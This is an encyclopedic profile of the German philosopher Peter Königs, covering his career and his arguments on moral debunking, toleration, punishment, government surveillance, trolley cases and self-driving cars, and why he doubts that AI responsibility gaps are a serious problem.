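# Peter Königs: philosopher of ethics and technology

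## Who is Peter Königs, and how did he come to work on AI?

Peter Königs is a German moral philosopher who writes mostly about the ethics of artificial intelligence and data. He has been a junior professor at TU Dortmund, a university in western Germany, since 1 September 2023. His post is in practical philosophy, which in Germany covers ethics and political philosophy, with a focus on the challenges of new technologies.

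He is best known for his view on responsibility for harm caused by autonomous systems. These are machines, such as self-driving cars or robotic weapons, that act in complex surroundings without specific human instructions for each act. If one of them kills somebody, blame is hard to assign because the engineer could not predict what it would do, the operator never told it to do that, and few people think the machine itself can deserve blame. Many philosophers have concluded that there may then be nobody to hold responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs argued that it is unclear when such gaps occur and that there is not much reason to worry about them if they do.

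In a reply, Marc Champagne named this position "Königs' compromise" and called it novel. Champagne reads Königs as maintaining that the gaps exist, but in the article Königs wrote only that he was "open to their existence" and left it to the other side to show where they arise.

Königs works in moral psychology, political philosophy and the ethics of technology. He came to the ethics of technology last, and AI is his newest subject. Moral psychology is the study of how people arrive at moral judgements and what moves them to act on them, and it draws on experiments as well as philosophy. Political philosophy concerns what states may do to their citizens and what people living under one government owe each other. The ethics of technology concerns right and wrong in how people build, sell and use technology.

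### Education and posts

Königs studied philosophy and politics at Tübingen in Germany and spent the academic year 2008-09 at Sciences Po in Paris. He took his Magister, the old German equivalent of a master's degree, at Tübingen in 2012 and an MPhil in philosophy at Cambridge in 2013. He finished his doctorate at Tübingen in 2018. TU Dortmund lists a research stay in Cambridge in 2016, during the doctorate.

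Königs wrote his dissertation, *Problems for Moral Debunkers*, under the supervision of Sabine Döring, and Tübingen accepted it on 19 December 2018. A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that it comes from an unreliable or irrelevant source. In his abstract, Königs gives the pattern as "You just believe that because...". Philosophers used to dismiss such arguments as examples of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origins instead of by the reasons for it. The arguments have since become popular again, especially in moral philosophy, where their proponents draw on evolutionary biology, neuroscience and psychological experiments. Königs analysed three of them and concluded that they have more sceptical implications than people had realised.

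De Gruyter published the dissertation as a book in 2022, with the subtitle *On the Logic and Limits of Empirically Informed Ethics*. His best-known article on AI came out the same year, but he had finished the research for the book before he published anything about technology.

Königs then worked as a postdoc, a researcher on a fixed-term contract after the doctorate, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in 2018-19, RWTH Aachen University from 2019 to 2021, and the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management in 2021-22. He was an assistant professor at Utrecht University's Ethics Institute in 2022-23 before he moved to Dortmund.

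TU Dortmund calls his position there "Juniorprofessor" in German and both "Professor" and "Assistant Professorship" in English. Germany created the junior professorship in 2002 so that scholars could run their own research and teaching soon after the doctorate. Until then, scholars usually qualified for a full professorship through the Habilitation, a second and larger thesis, often written while working under an established professor. A junior professor typically gets three years, and about three more if an evaluation goes well. Only some of these posts lead to a permanent chair. On that schedule, Königs's first three years would have ended in August 2026. TU Dortmund still lists the junior professorship as his latest post.

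### From moral judgement to machines

Königs does not seem to have explained in print why he turned to technology, so any account has to be inferred from his posts, his funding and the dates of his papers.

The dates of his publications suggest that Königs worked on surveillance before he turned to AI. The eight articles he published between 2012 and 2018 deal with patriotism, punishment, toleration and moral psychology, and none has a technical subject. In 2020 he wrote the introduction to a special issue of *Moral Philosophy and Politics* on state mass surveillance. Special issues take a long time to put together, so he may well have started on it in Karlsruhe, where he belonged to the philosophy research group CompPhil²MMAE. He has kept his tie to Karlsruhe through a joint project on state mass surveillance with Christian Seidel of KIT. Seidel leads the part on the autonomy of the people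 under surveillance, and Königs leads the part on liberal democracy. His 2022 article on government surveillance, privacy and legitimacy belongs to the same line of work.

Königs seems to have started working on AI when he moved to Aachen. RWTH Aachen is a technical university, and its Applied Ethics group, led by Saskia Nagel, is meant to connect ethics with the engineering subjects. AI and big data are among the group's main topics. Königs almost certainly worked in this group, because he published with Nagel three times, thanked her in the article on responsibility gaps, and later edited a collection on AI with two colleagues who were both members.

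That article also lists its funder as Internet of Production, a research cluster in Aachen, though Königs had moved to Frankfurt by the time it appeared. The cluster is a Cluster of Excellence, funded by a large grant that German universities win in a national competition and spend on one broad theme over several years. IKV, an Aachen institute for plastics processing that takes part in the cluster, reported that funding would start on 1 January 2019 and initially last seven years. Melanie Buchsbaum, a managing director at RWTH Aachen, put the total at about 50 million euros and the number of scientists at more than 200.

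The cluster's theme is networked manufacturing. According to the Excellence Strategy, the national programme behind the grant, the aim is to make data from the development, production and use of goods available across all three areas in real time, in a form that suits each user. Engineers and computer scientists make up much of the cluster, which also includes economists and psychologists. The German Research Foundation (DFG) now lists it as "Internet of Sustainable Production", under the same grant number, and the goal has shifted towards products and machines that firms can upgrade and use for longer.

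Baier, Brauner and colleagues described the cluster's research on people at work, including a strand on ethics. This strand covers how new kinds of workplace change the understanding of responsibility and affect values such as autonomy and privacy. Königs did not co-write the description, but his later subjects match it closely.

He did co-author other work from the cluster, including two papers on production from 2020 and 2022. These are by the same Königs, although they are very unlike the rest of his work. Both are listed under the same ORCID, a researcher's permanent identification number, as the article on responsibility gaps. Nagel is a co-author of both, and the 2020 paper acknowledges the same grant as that article.

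The first of them, *A Research Framework for Human Aspects in the Internet of Production* (Brauner, Brillowski and colleagues, 2020), sets out a plan for studying how digital manufacturing affects people in a company, from the shop floor up to management. The plan covers ethics, ergonomics and whether workers accept the new systems. Königs is fourth of the sixteen authors, but the first nine are listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't indicate how much he wrote.

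Among works on management and industrial change, the bibliography lists several books on privacy and surveillance, and also Andreas Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap*, one of the standard references on the problem. Some of the web pages it cites were accessed in November and December 2019. So the group was writing during Königs's first year in Aachen or not long after, and someone in it was already thinking about responsibility gaps. Nagel and Königs are the most likely candidates.

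The 2022 paper is three pages long and has 23 authors. In *Modelling Human Factors in Cyber Physical Production Systems*, Mertens, Brauner and colleagues (2022) proposed extending the "digital shadow" to workers. The term is the cluster's name for a condensed set of data about a physical object such as a machine. A worker's shadow would contain data on their characteristics, behaviour and current state, and the paper discussed the threats and benefits of this. Mertens, Pütz and colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2021, also with Königs as a co-author. Königs was writing about state surveillance at the time, so the problems raised by keeping a running model of factory staff must have been familiar to him.

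Königs was one of the cluster's postdocs, not a leading figure in it, and he probably contributed the ethics. The DFG's list of participating researchers includes Nagel but not Königs, and Königs leaves all three group papers out of his own list of publications.

The article on responsibility gaps hardly mentions the factory either. Its opening list of examples includes work robots, along with self-driving cars, weapons and medical and legal AI, but Königs argues from the cases of an engineer with an unpredictable vehicle and a commander with an autonomous weapon. The Aachen post can explain why a moral psychologist had the time and occasion to read about AI and blame, but not the view he reached, for which his older work is a better guide. In a footnote, he says he doubts that retribution is morally permissible and cites his own 2013 article on punishment. Someone who already has such doubts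 will be less troubled than others by a harm for which nobody deserves to suffer.

### The collection on AI and responsibility

While he was still in Aachen, Königs also began to edit other people's work on the subject. With Niël Conradie and Hendrik Kempt, he invited articles for a collection on AI and responsibility, with a deadline of 30 June 2021. The two questions in the *Philosophy and Technology* call for papers were whether responsible AI is possible and what it would look like, and who, if anybody, is responsible for what a highly autonomous AI does.

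In November 2022, when Königs was in Utrecht, Conradie, Kempt and Königs (2022) published *Introduction to the Topical Collection on AI and Responsibility*, which presents seven articles. Two argue against holding machines themselves responsible. Another interprets gender bias in AI as a failure to give women due recognition, and another proposes a way of distributing responsibility for medical AI that keeps it with humans rather than the technology.

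The remaining three deal with responsibility gaps directly. Kevin Baum and co-authors want a human in the loop who has access to the reasons behind a system's recommendation. Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler suggest that the dispute is partly about which concept of responsibility people ought to use. John Danaher is more optimistic than Königs and argues that the gaps may sometimes be welcome, because they let people hand painful choices to a machine. The editors wrote that the dominant view in the literature is that such gaps are a problem that needs fixing, which puts Königs in a minority in his field.

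His own article appeared outside the collection, in *Ethics and Information Technology*, with a note that the collection's articles had come out too late for him to consider them properly. The collection belongs to *Philosophy & Technology*, which issued the call for papers and published the introduction as article 97 of volume 35. Bibliographies also contain a second entry for Conradie and colleagues that wrongly places the introduction in *Ethics and Information Technology*. The error may have arisen because Königs's article appeared there, or because of a mix-up at Springer, which publishes both journals.

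By 2022, Königs had shifted his focus to technology. He published five articles that year, counting the introduction, and four were about technology. He also continued to work on his older subjects. In 2024, he and Gregor Hochstetter edited a special issue of *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* on moral psychology and moral education. He brought some of his earlier themes into his work on technology as well. For example, he wrote about wellbeing in a 2022 article and returned to it in a 2025 article about robots.

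### Main publications

- 2013: *The expressivist account of punishment, retribution, and the emotions*
- 2016: *Die Idee der Toleranz* ("The idea of toleration")
- 2018: *Two Types of Debunking Arguments*
- 2018: *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*
- 2020: *Experimental Ethics, Intuitions, and Morally Irrelevant Factors*
- 2021: *The Simplicity of Toleration*
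- 2022: *Problems for Moral Debunkers* (book)
- 2022: *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*
- 2022: *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What is the Problem?*
- 2022: *What is Techno-Optimism?*
- 2022: *Why Be a Subjectivist About Wellbeing?*
- 2023: *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*
- 2024: *In Defense of "Surveillance Capitalism"*
- 2025: *No wellbeing for robots (and hence no rights)*
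- 2026: *What even are AI-generated responsibility gaps?*

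## What has he argued in moral psychology and political philosophy?

Before he wrote about machines, Königs worked mainly on how far people can trust their moral reactions. Philosophers often test a moral theory against what most people feel about a particular case. Psychologists now have theories about where those feelings come from, and Königs asked whether these theories can settle any ethical questions.

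### Greene's brain scans

Much of this work responds to Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist who used trolley dilemmas in brain-imaging experiments on moral judgement. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is permissible. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people think this is wrong.

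Greene and his colleagues found that dilemmas like Footbridge engaged brain areas associated with emotion, while dilemmas like Switch increased activity in areas associated with working memory. In a second study, they looked at Footbridge-like dilemmas that people took a long time to answer. When people accepted the sacrifice, areas linked to reasoning were more active.

Greene explained the results with a dual-process theory. Deontological judgements, which appeal to duties and rights, are quick and emotional. Utilitarian judgements, which aim only at the greatest total welfare, are slow and reasoned. He took this to count against deontology and in favour of utilitarianism.

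In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), Berker objected that Greene either infers too much from the emotional or evolved origin of deontological intuitions or relies on premises that make the brain data unnecessary. An appeal to evolution also threatens utilitarian intuitions. Greene's more promising argument is that deontological intuitions respond to morally irrelevant factors. In a 2009 study, his group found that people's judgements depend partly on whether the agent uses muscle power to harm the victim, and hardly anyone thinks this matters morally. This argument needs only a claim about what triggers the intuition and a claim about whether the trigger matters, so it would work equally well if the intuition came from a brain area not associated with emotion.

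Greene answered Berker. In *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, Königs (2018) examined whether any version of the argument could be saved. He required that the findings contribute to the argument and that the argument be sound.

Greene answered that utilitarian judgements are unlikely to fall to a similar attack, because they come from reasoning rather than gut feeling. Königs replied with a version of Switch in which the person on the side track is your own child. Utilitarians would still divert the trolley, and many people would say that this misses something important. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell had pointed out that this objection is weaker than Greene's, because utilitarians deny that kinship matters, whereas even deontologists agree that muscle power doesn't. Königs agreed but did not think utilitarians could dismiss such a common objection.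 Even if some gut feelings are unreliable, that may not be because they are gut feelings, and reasoned judgements can also be faulty.

De Neys (2020) gave a related warning in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*. People tend to associate deliberate thinking with correct answers, so they may conclude that utilitarian judgements are correct because they are deliberate. De Neys presented evidence against this association and against the idea that utilitarian judgements come from deliberate thinking. On the second point he went further than Königs, who disputed only the ethical implications of Greene's psychology.

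Greene had another argument that does depend on dual-process theory. He suggested that quick reactions work well for familiar problems, such as selfishness within a group, because evolution, culture and experience have shaped them for that purpose. For unfamiliar problems, such as climate change or conflicts between groups, people should switch to slow, utilitarian thinking. Königs objected that this argument assumes what the goals are, which is what deontologists and utilitarians disagree about. He also doubted that experience corrects moral reactions as reliably as Greene thought. A child who touches a hot stove feels pain, but somebody who is wrong about capital punishment may never find out. Finally, he thought utilitarianism a hopeless remedy for conflicts between groups, since Christians and Muslims, for example, will not settle their differences by all becoming utilitarians.

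More elaborate deontological theories, such as Kant's, do not simply appeal to gut feeling, but Greene dismissed them as confabulation, meaning reasons that people invent afterwards for what they already felt. He compared their defenders to a woman who says she chooses men for their wit and intelligence, although height predicts her choices perfectly. Königs saw some truth in this but thought the brain scans were unnecessary. To find out whether the theories merely repeat people's intuitions, he argued, one can compare the two directly. Measuring emotional arousal instead would be needlessly indirect, like predicting the woman's choices from the men's genes for height rather than from their height.

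In a footnote, Königs added that the charge of confabulation is an ad hominem attack with no place in scholarly debate. He also discussed the charge in *Two Types of Debunking Arguments* (2018), where he used the attack on deontology by Greene and Peter Singer, another utilitarian, to distinguish two kinds of debunking. Greene and Singer explain away emotional intuitions and dismiss complex theories as rationalisation, and the distinction seems to follow this difference in target. The origin of an intuition matters a great deal because the intuition may have little behind it except the feeling that it is true, whereas a critic can assess a theory's arguments without asking what motivated its author.

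The neuroscience article left open whether survey findings about what triggers intuitions can advance moral theory. Königs returned to the subject in *Experimental Ethics, Intuitions, and Morally Irrelevant Factors* (2020), and he revised material from both articles for his book on debunking. In the 2018 article, he had already granted that the finding about muscle power undermines some deontological intuitions. He denied that one could establish utilitarianism this way, because its critics can use the same kind of argument.

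### From trolleys to self-driving cars

Königs applied these ideas to machines in his 2023 article on trolleys and self-driving cars. A self-driving car may face a crash in which somebody will die whatever it does, and its makers have to decide in advance how it should respond. This resembles a trolley dilemma, but philosophers disagree about whether the comparison helps makers decide.

Königs treats the trolley problem as a paradox. People judge that sacrificing one person is permissible in Switch and wrong in Footbridge, yet the cases don't seem to differ in any way that matters morally. If they don't, they should get the same verdict. An "optimistic" solution would identify a morally relevant difference. One candidate is the difference between intending a death and merely foreseeing it. The bystander's plan in Switch would work even if the one worker weren't there, whereas the plan in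 Footbridge uses the heavy person's body as a brake.

In a third case, Trapdoor, the agent drops the heavy person onto the track by operating a switch. As in Footbridge, the plan uses the person's body as a brake, and the same number of people die and live. But Greene found that most people accept the sacrifice in Trapdoor and reject it in Footbridge. The distinction between intending and foreseeing can't explain this difference, and it is hard to imagine a respectable moral principle that could. Königs therefore prefers a "pessimistic" solution. He thinks people's reactions to these cases probably follow morally arbitrary factors, even though nobody has yet identified them all, and that philosophers should stop relying on these reactions.

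So designers can't take a crash rule from the trolley cases. Nyholm and Smids had also criticised the analogy in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, pointing to important differences between the two kinds of case. Königs agrees that carmakers, unlike the person in a trolley case, decide long in advance, together with other parties and under uncertainty, and that their decisions raise questions of legal responsibility. A verdict about one trolley case therefore almost never transfers directly to a crash. But he thinks a sound principle would transfer. If intending harm were worse than merely foreseeing it, this would presumably be true on the road as well, alongside other considerations. His objection is that philosophers have searched for such a principle for decades without success.

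Königs recommends that designers distrust their gut reactions to particular crashes and start from more general judgements, for example that killing fewer people is better than killing more, or that people in cars must not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians. Another is that it seems more acceptable to kill somebody who is taking part in traffic than somebody sitting in a pavement café. He admits that such principles are open to dispute and hard to apply, and they do not amount to a finished set of rules.

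This advice departs from reflective equilibrium, a common method in ethics in which philosophers adjust general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. It also casts doubt on drawing moral conclusions from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected millions of people's answers to simplified crash dilemmas. Königs found the results fascinating, but he thinks the kind of reaction they record is confused.

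One might object that general principles only summarise our reactions to cases, so unreliable reactions would make the principles unreliable too. Königs answers that trolley and crash cases could be only a tiny part of the cases they summarise. A harder problem is that he relies on the differences between trolley cases and car crashes when he rejects direct analogies, but on their similarity when he extends his distrust of intuitions from one to the other. He replies that real crashes add risk and the unpredictable behaviour of other people, which are more likely to confuse intuition than to improve it. This is plausible, but it only shifts the burden of proof, which is all he claims to do, and doesn't show that reactions to crashes are in fact unreliable.

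### Toleration

In political philosophy, Königs has written about toleration since at least 2013. His paper *The Simplicity of Toleration* also appeared as a chapter in *The Politics and Ethics of Toleration* (2021), edited by Johannes Drerup and Michael Kühler. Tolerating something requires both disapproving of it and putting up with it. This makes toleration look paradoxical, because it is unclear why putting up with what is wrong should be a virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the solution is to distinguish different kinds of moral reasons, so that some higher-order reasons support toleration even where a person has moral reasons to object.

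Königs thinks that philosophers have made the problem harder by being vague about what "putting up with" means. On his definition, tolerant people may interfere with a way of life they reject, as long as they do so with some civility, decency and benevolence. They can argue against it or send missionaries. Interference becomes intolerant when it uses particularly vicious means, such as hate campaigns and physical coercion, including coercion by the state. Toleration so defined does not require anyone to leave a wrong unopposed, and it is fairly easy to see why people should avoid vicious ways of opposing it.

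He illustrates this with the Christian owners of a pizzeria who said they would serve gay couples but would not cater a gay wedding. Königs argues that the refusal may be discriminatory or bigoted but is not intolerant, because the owners merely decline to take part and the couple can easily find another caterer. He does consider it intolerant to incite a smear campaign that closes the restaurant, or to force the owners by law to cater such weddings.

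The last verdict is the most contestable. Since Königs counts state coercion as a typical form of intolerance, a law against discrimination can count as less tolerant than the discrimination it forbids. He can still say that such a law is justified, because he thinks calling something intolerant does not settle every moral question about it. But many disputes about toleration then become disputes about something else, and he says little about where the limits of toleration should lie. He does reject the idea that toleration is a sham because it must have limits, and the demand that its justification avoid every controversial premise.

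Königs criticised Achim Lohmar's account of toleration in a German journal in 2013. Lohmar (2015) replied in the same journal with *The Forbearance Conception of Tolerance*, and Königs published another article on toleration there a year later.

### Punishment

In *The Expressivist Account of Punishment, Retribution, and the Emotions*, Königs (2013) asked whether moral emotions can justify making wrongdoers suffer. He mainly criticized Christopher Bennett's view that the state should punish because punishment is the fitting way to express condemnation. Königs replied that people can condemn a crime without hurting anyone. Bennett argues that suffering is a fitting symbol because offenders have lost some of their dignity. Königs argued that this makes sense only if offenders deserve to suffer, in which case desert justifies the punishment and the appeal to expression is unnecessary.

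Antony Duff argues that punishment also serves to help offenders repent and reform. Königs considered this a better kind of argument but doubted that punishment has this effect. Punishment can make offenders resentful instead of sorry, and meetings between offenders and victims may work better. Igor Primoratz argues that a law would be empty if nobody suffered for breaking it. Königs accepted that the public must respond to crimes in some way, but not that the response has to be painful.

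He then considered whether the wish to punish makes sense as part of indignation, as the wish to flee makes sense as part of fear. Fleeing can give frightened people the safety they want, but indignant people want the offender to have acted differently, and punishment can't change the past. Jean Hampton had suggested that punishment corrects the offender's claim to be worth more than the victim. Königs answered that overpowering offenders shows only that they are weaker, which is no evidence that everybody has equal worth.

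He suspected that the urge to punish evolved because it helped groups cooperate. If so, the feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is poor evidence that they do. This evolutionary debunking argument is in tension with his later work. By 2018, he was warning that such arguments also threaten utilitarian intuitions, so it isn't obvious that they would discredit retribution without also discrediting the concern for people's welfare that is supposed to replace it. But he presented the evolutionary account cautiously in 2013, and his criticism of Bennett does not depend on it.

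He also did not conclude that all punishment is wrong. In his view, the state may still punish to prevent crime, and it can then choose a form of punishment that also expresses condemnation. Some defenders of expressivism can accept part of this, since they claim only that expressing condemnation is part of what justifies punishment.

### Government surveillance

Königs raises his doubts about punishment again in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (2022), which covers surveillance by established democracies but not data collection by companies. He accepts the worries that somebody will look at the data and that the state will misuse it, but he denies that collecting it is objectionable in itself.

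To test this, he imagines an unrealistically good state that gathers huge amounts of data. Nobody looks at the data without authorisation, and the government uses them only to enforce laws legitimately and justly, with no risk that this will change. Königs admits he would feel uneasy even there, but he thinks the feeling comes from experience with real governments. He argues that people in such a state should welcome the extra security.

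Some philosophers define privacy as control over one's information, and others hold that people lose privacy only when somebody sees it. Kevin Macnish, who takes the second view, gives the example of a woman who leaves her diary in a café and gets it back unread. She lost control of the diary, but it seems odd to say she lost any privacy. Königs keeps both meanings and argues that little depends on the choice. Losing control matters because somebody might read or misuse the data, and in practice that risk is reason enough to worry.

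He thinks access, by contrast, is bad even if nothing else follows from it. If a perfectly discreet official reads someone's letters, that person still seems to have been harmed. Königs concedes that he is appealing to intuition here, and this is the weakest part of the argument. He explains away unease about perfectly safe collection as a habit learned from real states, and a critic could say the same of unease about perfectly discreet readers.

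Königs is more worried that surveillance enables governments to enforce laws they have no right to enforce than that it gives them access to people's data. Access alone does not explain why surveillance frightens people so much, since computers do most of the processing and officials see only a small part of the data. A democracy may decay and leave its surveillance system to an authoritarian successor. Even a healthy democracy may attach inhumane penalties to its laws. He argues that prison is too cruel a punishment for non-violent crimes, though he accepts it as a way of stopping terrorists and serial killers. His example of questionable enforcement is the US Drug Enforcement Administration's access to a vast database of phone records for the "war on drugs".

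His remaining, more sweeping reason draws on several leading theories of democracy, according to which laws are legitimate only if they result from free and open public debate, or if citizens have an equal share of control over the government. No existing democracy fully meets such standards. If these theories are right, many ordinary laws are of doubtful legitimacy, and so is the surveillance that enforces them. But this argument would count equally against the police and the courts. Königs concedes that his criticism is in a sense not about surveillance itself, but replies that surveillance makes the problem more urgent because it lets states enforce laws far more thoroughly than before.

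His arguments identify drawbacks of government surveillance, but preventing terrorist attacks might outweigh them. He does not call for an end to surveillance, and he thinks that each programme needs its own assessment. His current project on surveillance and liberal democracy addresses part of that assessment. According to CompPhil²MMAE, he is studying how the effects of surveillance on society depend on its purpose and on whether algorithms analyse the data.

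## Why does he doubt that AI responsibility gaps are a problem?

In his 2022 article on responsibility gaps, Königs answered a worry that dates back to 2004, when the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised it about machines that learn from experience. Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Matthias presented it as a dilemma. Society can either use such machines and accept that they will do things for which nobody is responsible, or do without them and lose their benefits.

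The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the worry to war in 2007. He held that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it, and that nobody would be responsible for killings by autonomous weapons. Königs calls people who share such worries "responsibility gap pessimists" and says they have to show when gaps arise and explain why those gaps matter.

### What counts as a gap

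Königs uses "responsibility" to mean moral rather than legal responsibility, and in particular accountability. A person is responsible in this sense if others can justly praise or blame her for something. He defines a responsibility gap as a case where an autonomous system does something and, because of the system's autonomy, nobody is responsible for it, including the programmer, the manufacturer, the operator and the machine itself. There is no gap in this sense if a programmer escapes blame because somebody else was controlling her, or if she is merely less responsible than she would otherwise be.

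The second condition separates gaps from the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. This problem can arise without any AI. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm. The committee will cut pay to finance new safety measures only if a majority approves each of three points. If each member rejects a different point, every point still passes by two votes to one, and the firm cuts pay even though no member accepted all three points.

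Königs expects some of his conclusions to apply to such cases, but he doesn't discuss them. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed AI gap is either the problem of many hands or a question about the responsibility of groups. That would support Königs's doubt that autonomy creates a new kind of gap, but also mean that he left out the part of the problem that matters.

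Some philosophers add a third condition, that people want to hold somebody to account. Danaher, for example, described the gap in 2016 as a mismatch between people's desire for retribution and the lack of anybody who deserves it. Königs treats this condition as optional, because one can ask whether it is bad that nobody is responsible even if nobody is looking for a culprit.

### The negligent engineer and the careful one

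Königs then asks when both of his conditions could hold. In his main example, an engineer designs, programs and operates a highly autonomous vehicle alone, so responsibility does not have to be divided among several people. She cannot control the vehicle once it sets off, or predict its behaviour with any precision, but she makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks. The vehicle makes a mistake and injures bystanders.

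Königs thinks she is to blame despite the vehicle's unpredictability, since she should have done more to limit the danger. She would be even more clearly blameworthy if she had known the risk was high or had wanted the vehicle to hurt somebody. From this he derives the plausibility constraint, according to which a responsibility gap can arise only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. Some philosophers hold that merely negligent people are never blameworthy, because they lacked the relevant state of mind. Königs answers that negligence would then be an excuse with any machine, so the lack of blame would not be due to the machine's autonomy.

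Now suppose the engineer had tested the vehicle thoroughly, kept it to quiet roads and fitted an emergency brake, but it still injured somebody in a way she could not reasonably have foreseen. Königs does not work through this version, but his argument depends on it. It seems unfair to blame her, so the first condition holds. But it would be just as unfair to blame a careful engineer whose ordinary car hurt somebody because of a fault that no reasonable inspection would have found. Both engineers are blameless because they took care, and the autonomy of the first one's vehicle seems to make no difference. To show that there is a gap, pessimists need to find behaviour that is blameless when an autonomous system causes the harm but would be blameworthy if a conventional machine had caused it.

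This leaves defenders of responsibility gaps with a dilemma. They can say that an AI system's autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, which would settle when gaps arise but is very hard to believe. Or they can accept the plausibility constraint, but then they must explain the remaining cases, and Königs thinks nobody has done so. He concludes that there is so far little reason to believe in responsibility gaps, not that none exist.

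Pessimists may have a better answer than he allows. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, mentions an autonomous weapon that does something people would regard as a war crime if a human had done it. The relevant comparison here is with a human agent rather than a conventional machine. If a careful commander sends out a well-trained soldier who unexpectedly shoots prisoners, the soldier is to blame but the commander is not. If the commander sends out a carefully tested weapon instead and it does the same, there is no soldier to blame.

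Königs considers a similar definition by Johannes Himmelreich, who asks whether a person would have been responsible for the same action. Königs objects that the answer depends on details the definition leaves open, because one can always imagine a human who had an excuse. This is a fair objection to the definition, but the details are easy to fill in for the case of the prisoners. So gaps probably could arise, and it matters a lot whether they would be bad.

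### Would people become careless?

The most intuitive reason to fear responsibility gaps is that people behave worse when they can't be blamed. Sparrow warned that prosecuting war crimes would become pointless, with disastrous consequences for how people fight wars. Deborah Johnson wrote that responsibility keeps developers under pressure to make their devices safe. Königs distinguishes three deterrents that a gap might remove: blame, the duty to compensate victims, and punishment. He asks whether it would be just to impose them, not whether people currently face them, because countries can change their laws.

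His answer relies on the plausibility constraint. The deterrents should discourage carelessness and malice, and gaps do not arise where people are careless or malicious. A manufacturer who skips safety tests can therefore still deserve blame, owe compensation and face punishment. A gap would excuse only people who took due care, which is how the deterrents are meant to make people behave.

Königs adds that compensation and punishment may not require blame. It might be fair to make people pay for damage they caused blamelessly, or to punish dangerous conduct to prevent more of it. He is sceptical of retribution, so he defends punishment here only as a deterrent, though he thinks it might also satisfy some of the public's desire for justice.

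This works in principle, but Königs admits that in practice it is hard to tell careful people from careless ones. AI is new and unpredictable, so it is difficult to say which risks his engineer should anticipate or how much effort she should put into reducing them. Some people will get more blame than they deserve and others less. He calls this an epistemic problem, meaning that somebody may well be responsible but it is hard to tell to what degree. It is not a responsibility gap in his sense, nor is it specific to AI. If a group of engineers tried to alter the climate and something went wrong, it would be just as unclear how much care would have made them blameless.

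Königs recommends assigning responsibility cautiously rather than giving up on it. But a manufacturer who expects that nobody will be able to prove carelessness has less reason to be careful, whether or not there is a responsibility gap, so part of the worry about incentives remains.

### Killing in war

Sparrow's main objection is that autonomous weapons violate *jus in bello*, the moral rules for conduct within a war. Königs lists the three most widely accepted rules. Fighters must distinguish civilians from military targets and intentionally attack only the latter. Any harm they foresee but do not intend must be proportionate to the military advantage. They must also use the least harmful means feasible.

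On one reading, Sparrow thinks that these rules cannot apply unless somebody is responsible for an attack. Königs replies that an attack can comply with them even if nobody is. It meets all three requirements if the weapon does not target civilians, causes no disproportionate harm and uses the least harmful feasible means. An attack that targets civilians breaks the rules whether or not anybody is responsible. This reply is convincing as far as the rules concern what happens on the battlefield. But the rule against targeting civilians also concerns intention, and Königs says little about whose intention counts when a weapon selects its own targets.

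On another reading, Sparrow is proposing a fourth rule, that somebody must be responsible for the deaths. He thinks armies owe their enemies at least this much respect, and that killing people when nobody is responsible treats them "like vermin". Königs considers this a weak reason against using the weapons, because saving even a single life matters more than sending a message of respect. A government could also send that message by building monuments to those whom autonomous weapons have killed, or commanders could observe a minute's silence. The best way to show respect for civilians may be to do everything possible not to kill them, which might even require autonomous weapons.

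Königs also points out that a lack of responsibility expresses disrespect only by convention, as Sparrow himself accepts. He thinks people should change or ignore a convention that stands in the way of something beneficial. He extends these replies to self-driving cars and work robots, in case anyone thinks they show disrespect to their victims too.

The weakness of this argument is that Königs treats respect mainly as a message. The remark about vermin suggests a stronger claim, that killing people wrongs them if nobody will answer for it, whatever the killing expresses, and a monument would not put that right. But Sparrow's concession about convention makes the stronger claim hard to defend. Sparrow's wording also allows for somebody to *accept* responsibility, which a commander could presumably do before using the weapon.

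Königs stresses that he has not made a case for killer robots, which may be objectionable for other reasons. He also grants that he has answered only two worries about responsibility gaps and that there may be others. For example, people may feel frustrated when they want to blame somebody and there is nobody to blame. He thinks this frustration is too minor to explain the level of alarm about AI, and he finds it odd to wish for more blameworthiness just to satisfy people's desire to blame.

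### Is a gap a problem by definition?

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), argues that Königs cannot both accept that responsibility gaps exist and deny that they are a problem. Anyone who calls an event a calamity has already said that it is bad, and Champagne thinks that "responsibility gap" works the same way, so Matthias could just as easily have called it "the responsibility problem".

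Königs had anticipated this. In a footnote, he discusses a definition by Sebastian Köhler and co-authors, on which a responsibility gap arises when it is "surely appropriate" to hold somebody responsible, although nobody is. He accepts this as a legitimate use of the term and says that, under this definition, his claim is that responsibility gaps do not exist. Champagne acknowledges the footnote and would count such a denial as "incremental progress", since it would at least be consistent.

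This part of the dispute is about what the word "gap" means. Königs's own two conditions for a gap don't require it to be bad, so he can consistently ask whether it is. Still, his position is easy to misclassify. Unlike Champagne, *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists him among those who challenge or deny that gaps exist.

Champagne also argues, more substantively, that if being able to assign responsibility is good because it discourages harm, then being unable to assign it must be bad. He also thinks Königs asks the impossible of his engineer, because nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous agent does, just as parents cannot with their adult children. Even a perfectly conscientious company could not control what its robot did after release, so in his view it makes no sense to blame the harm on carelessness.

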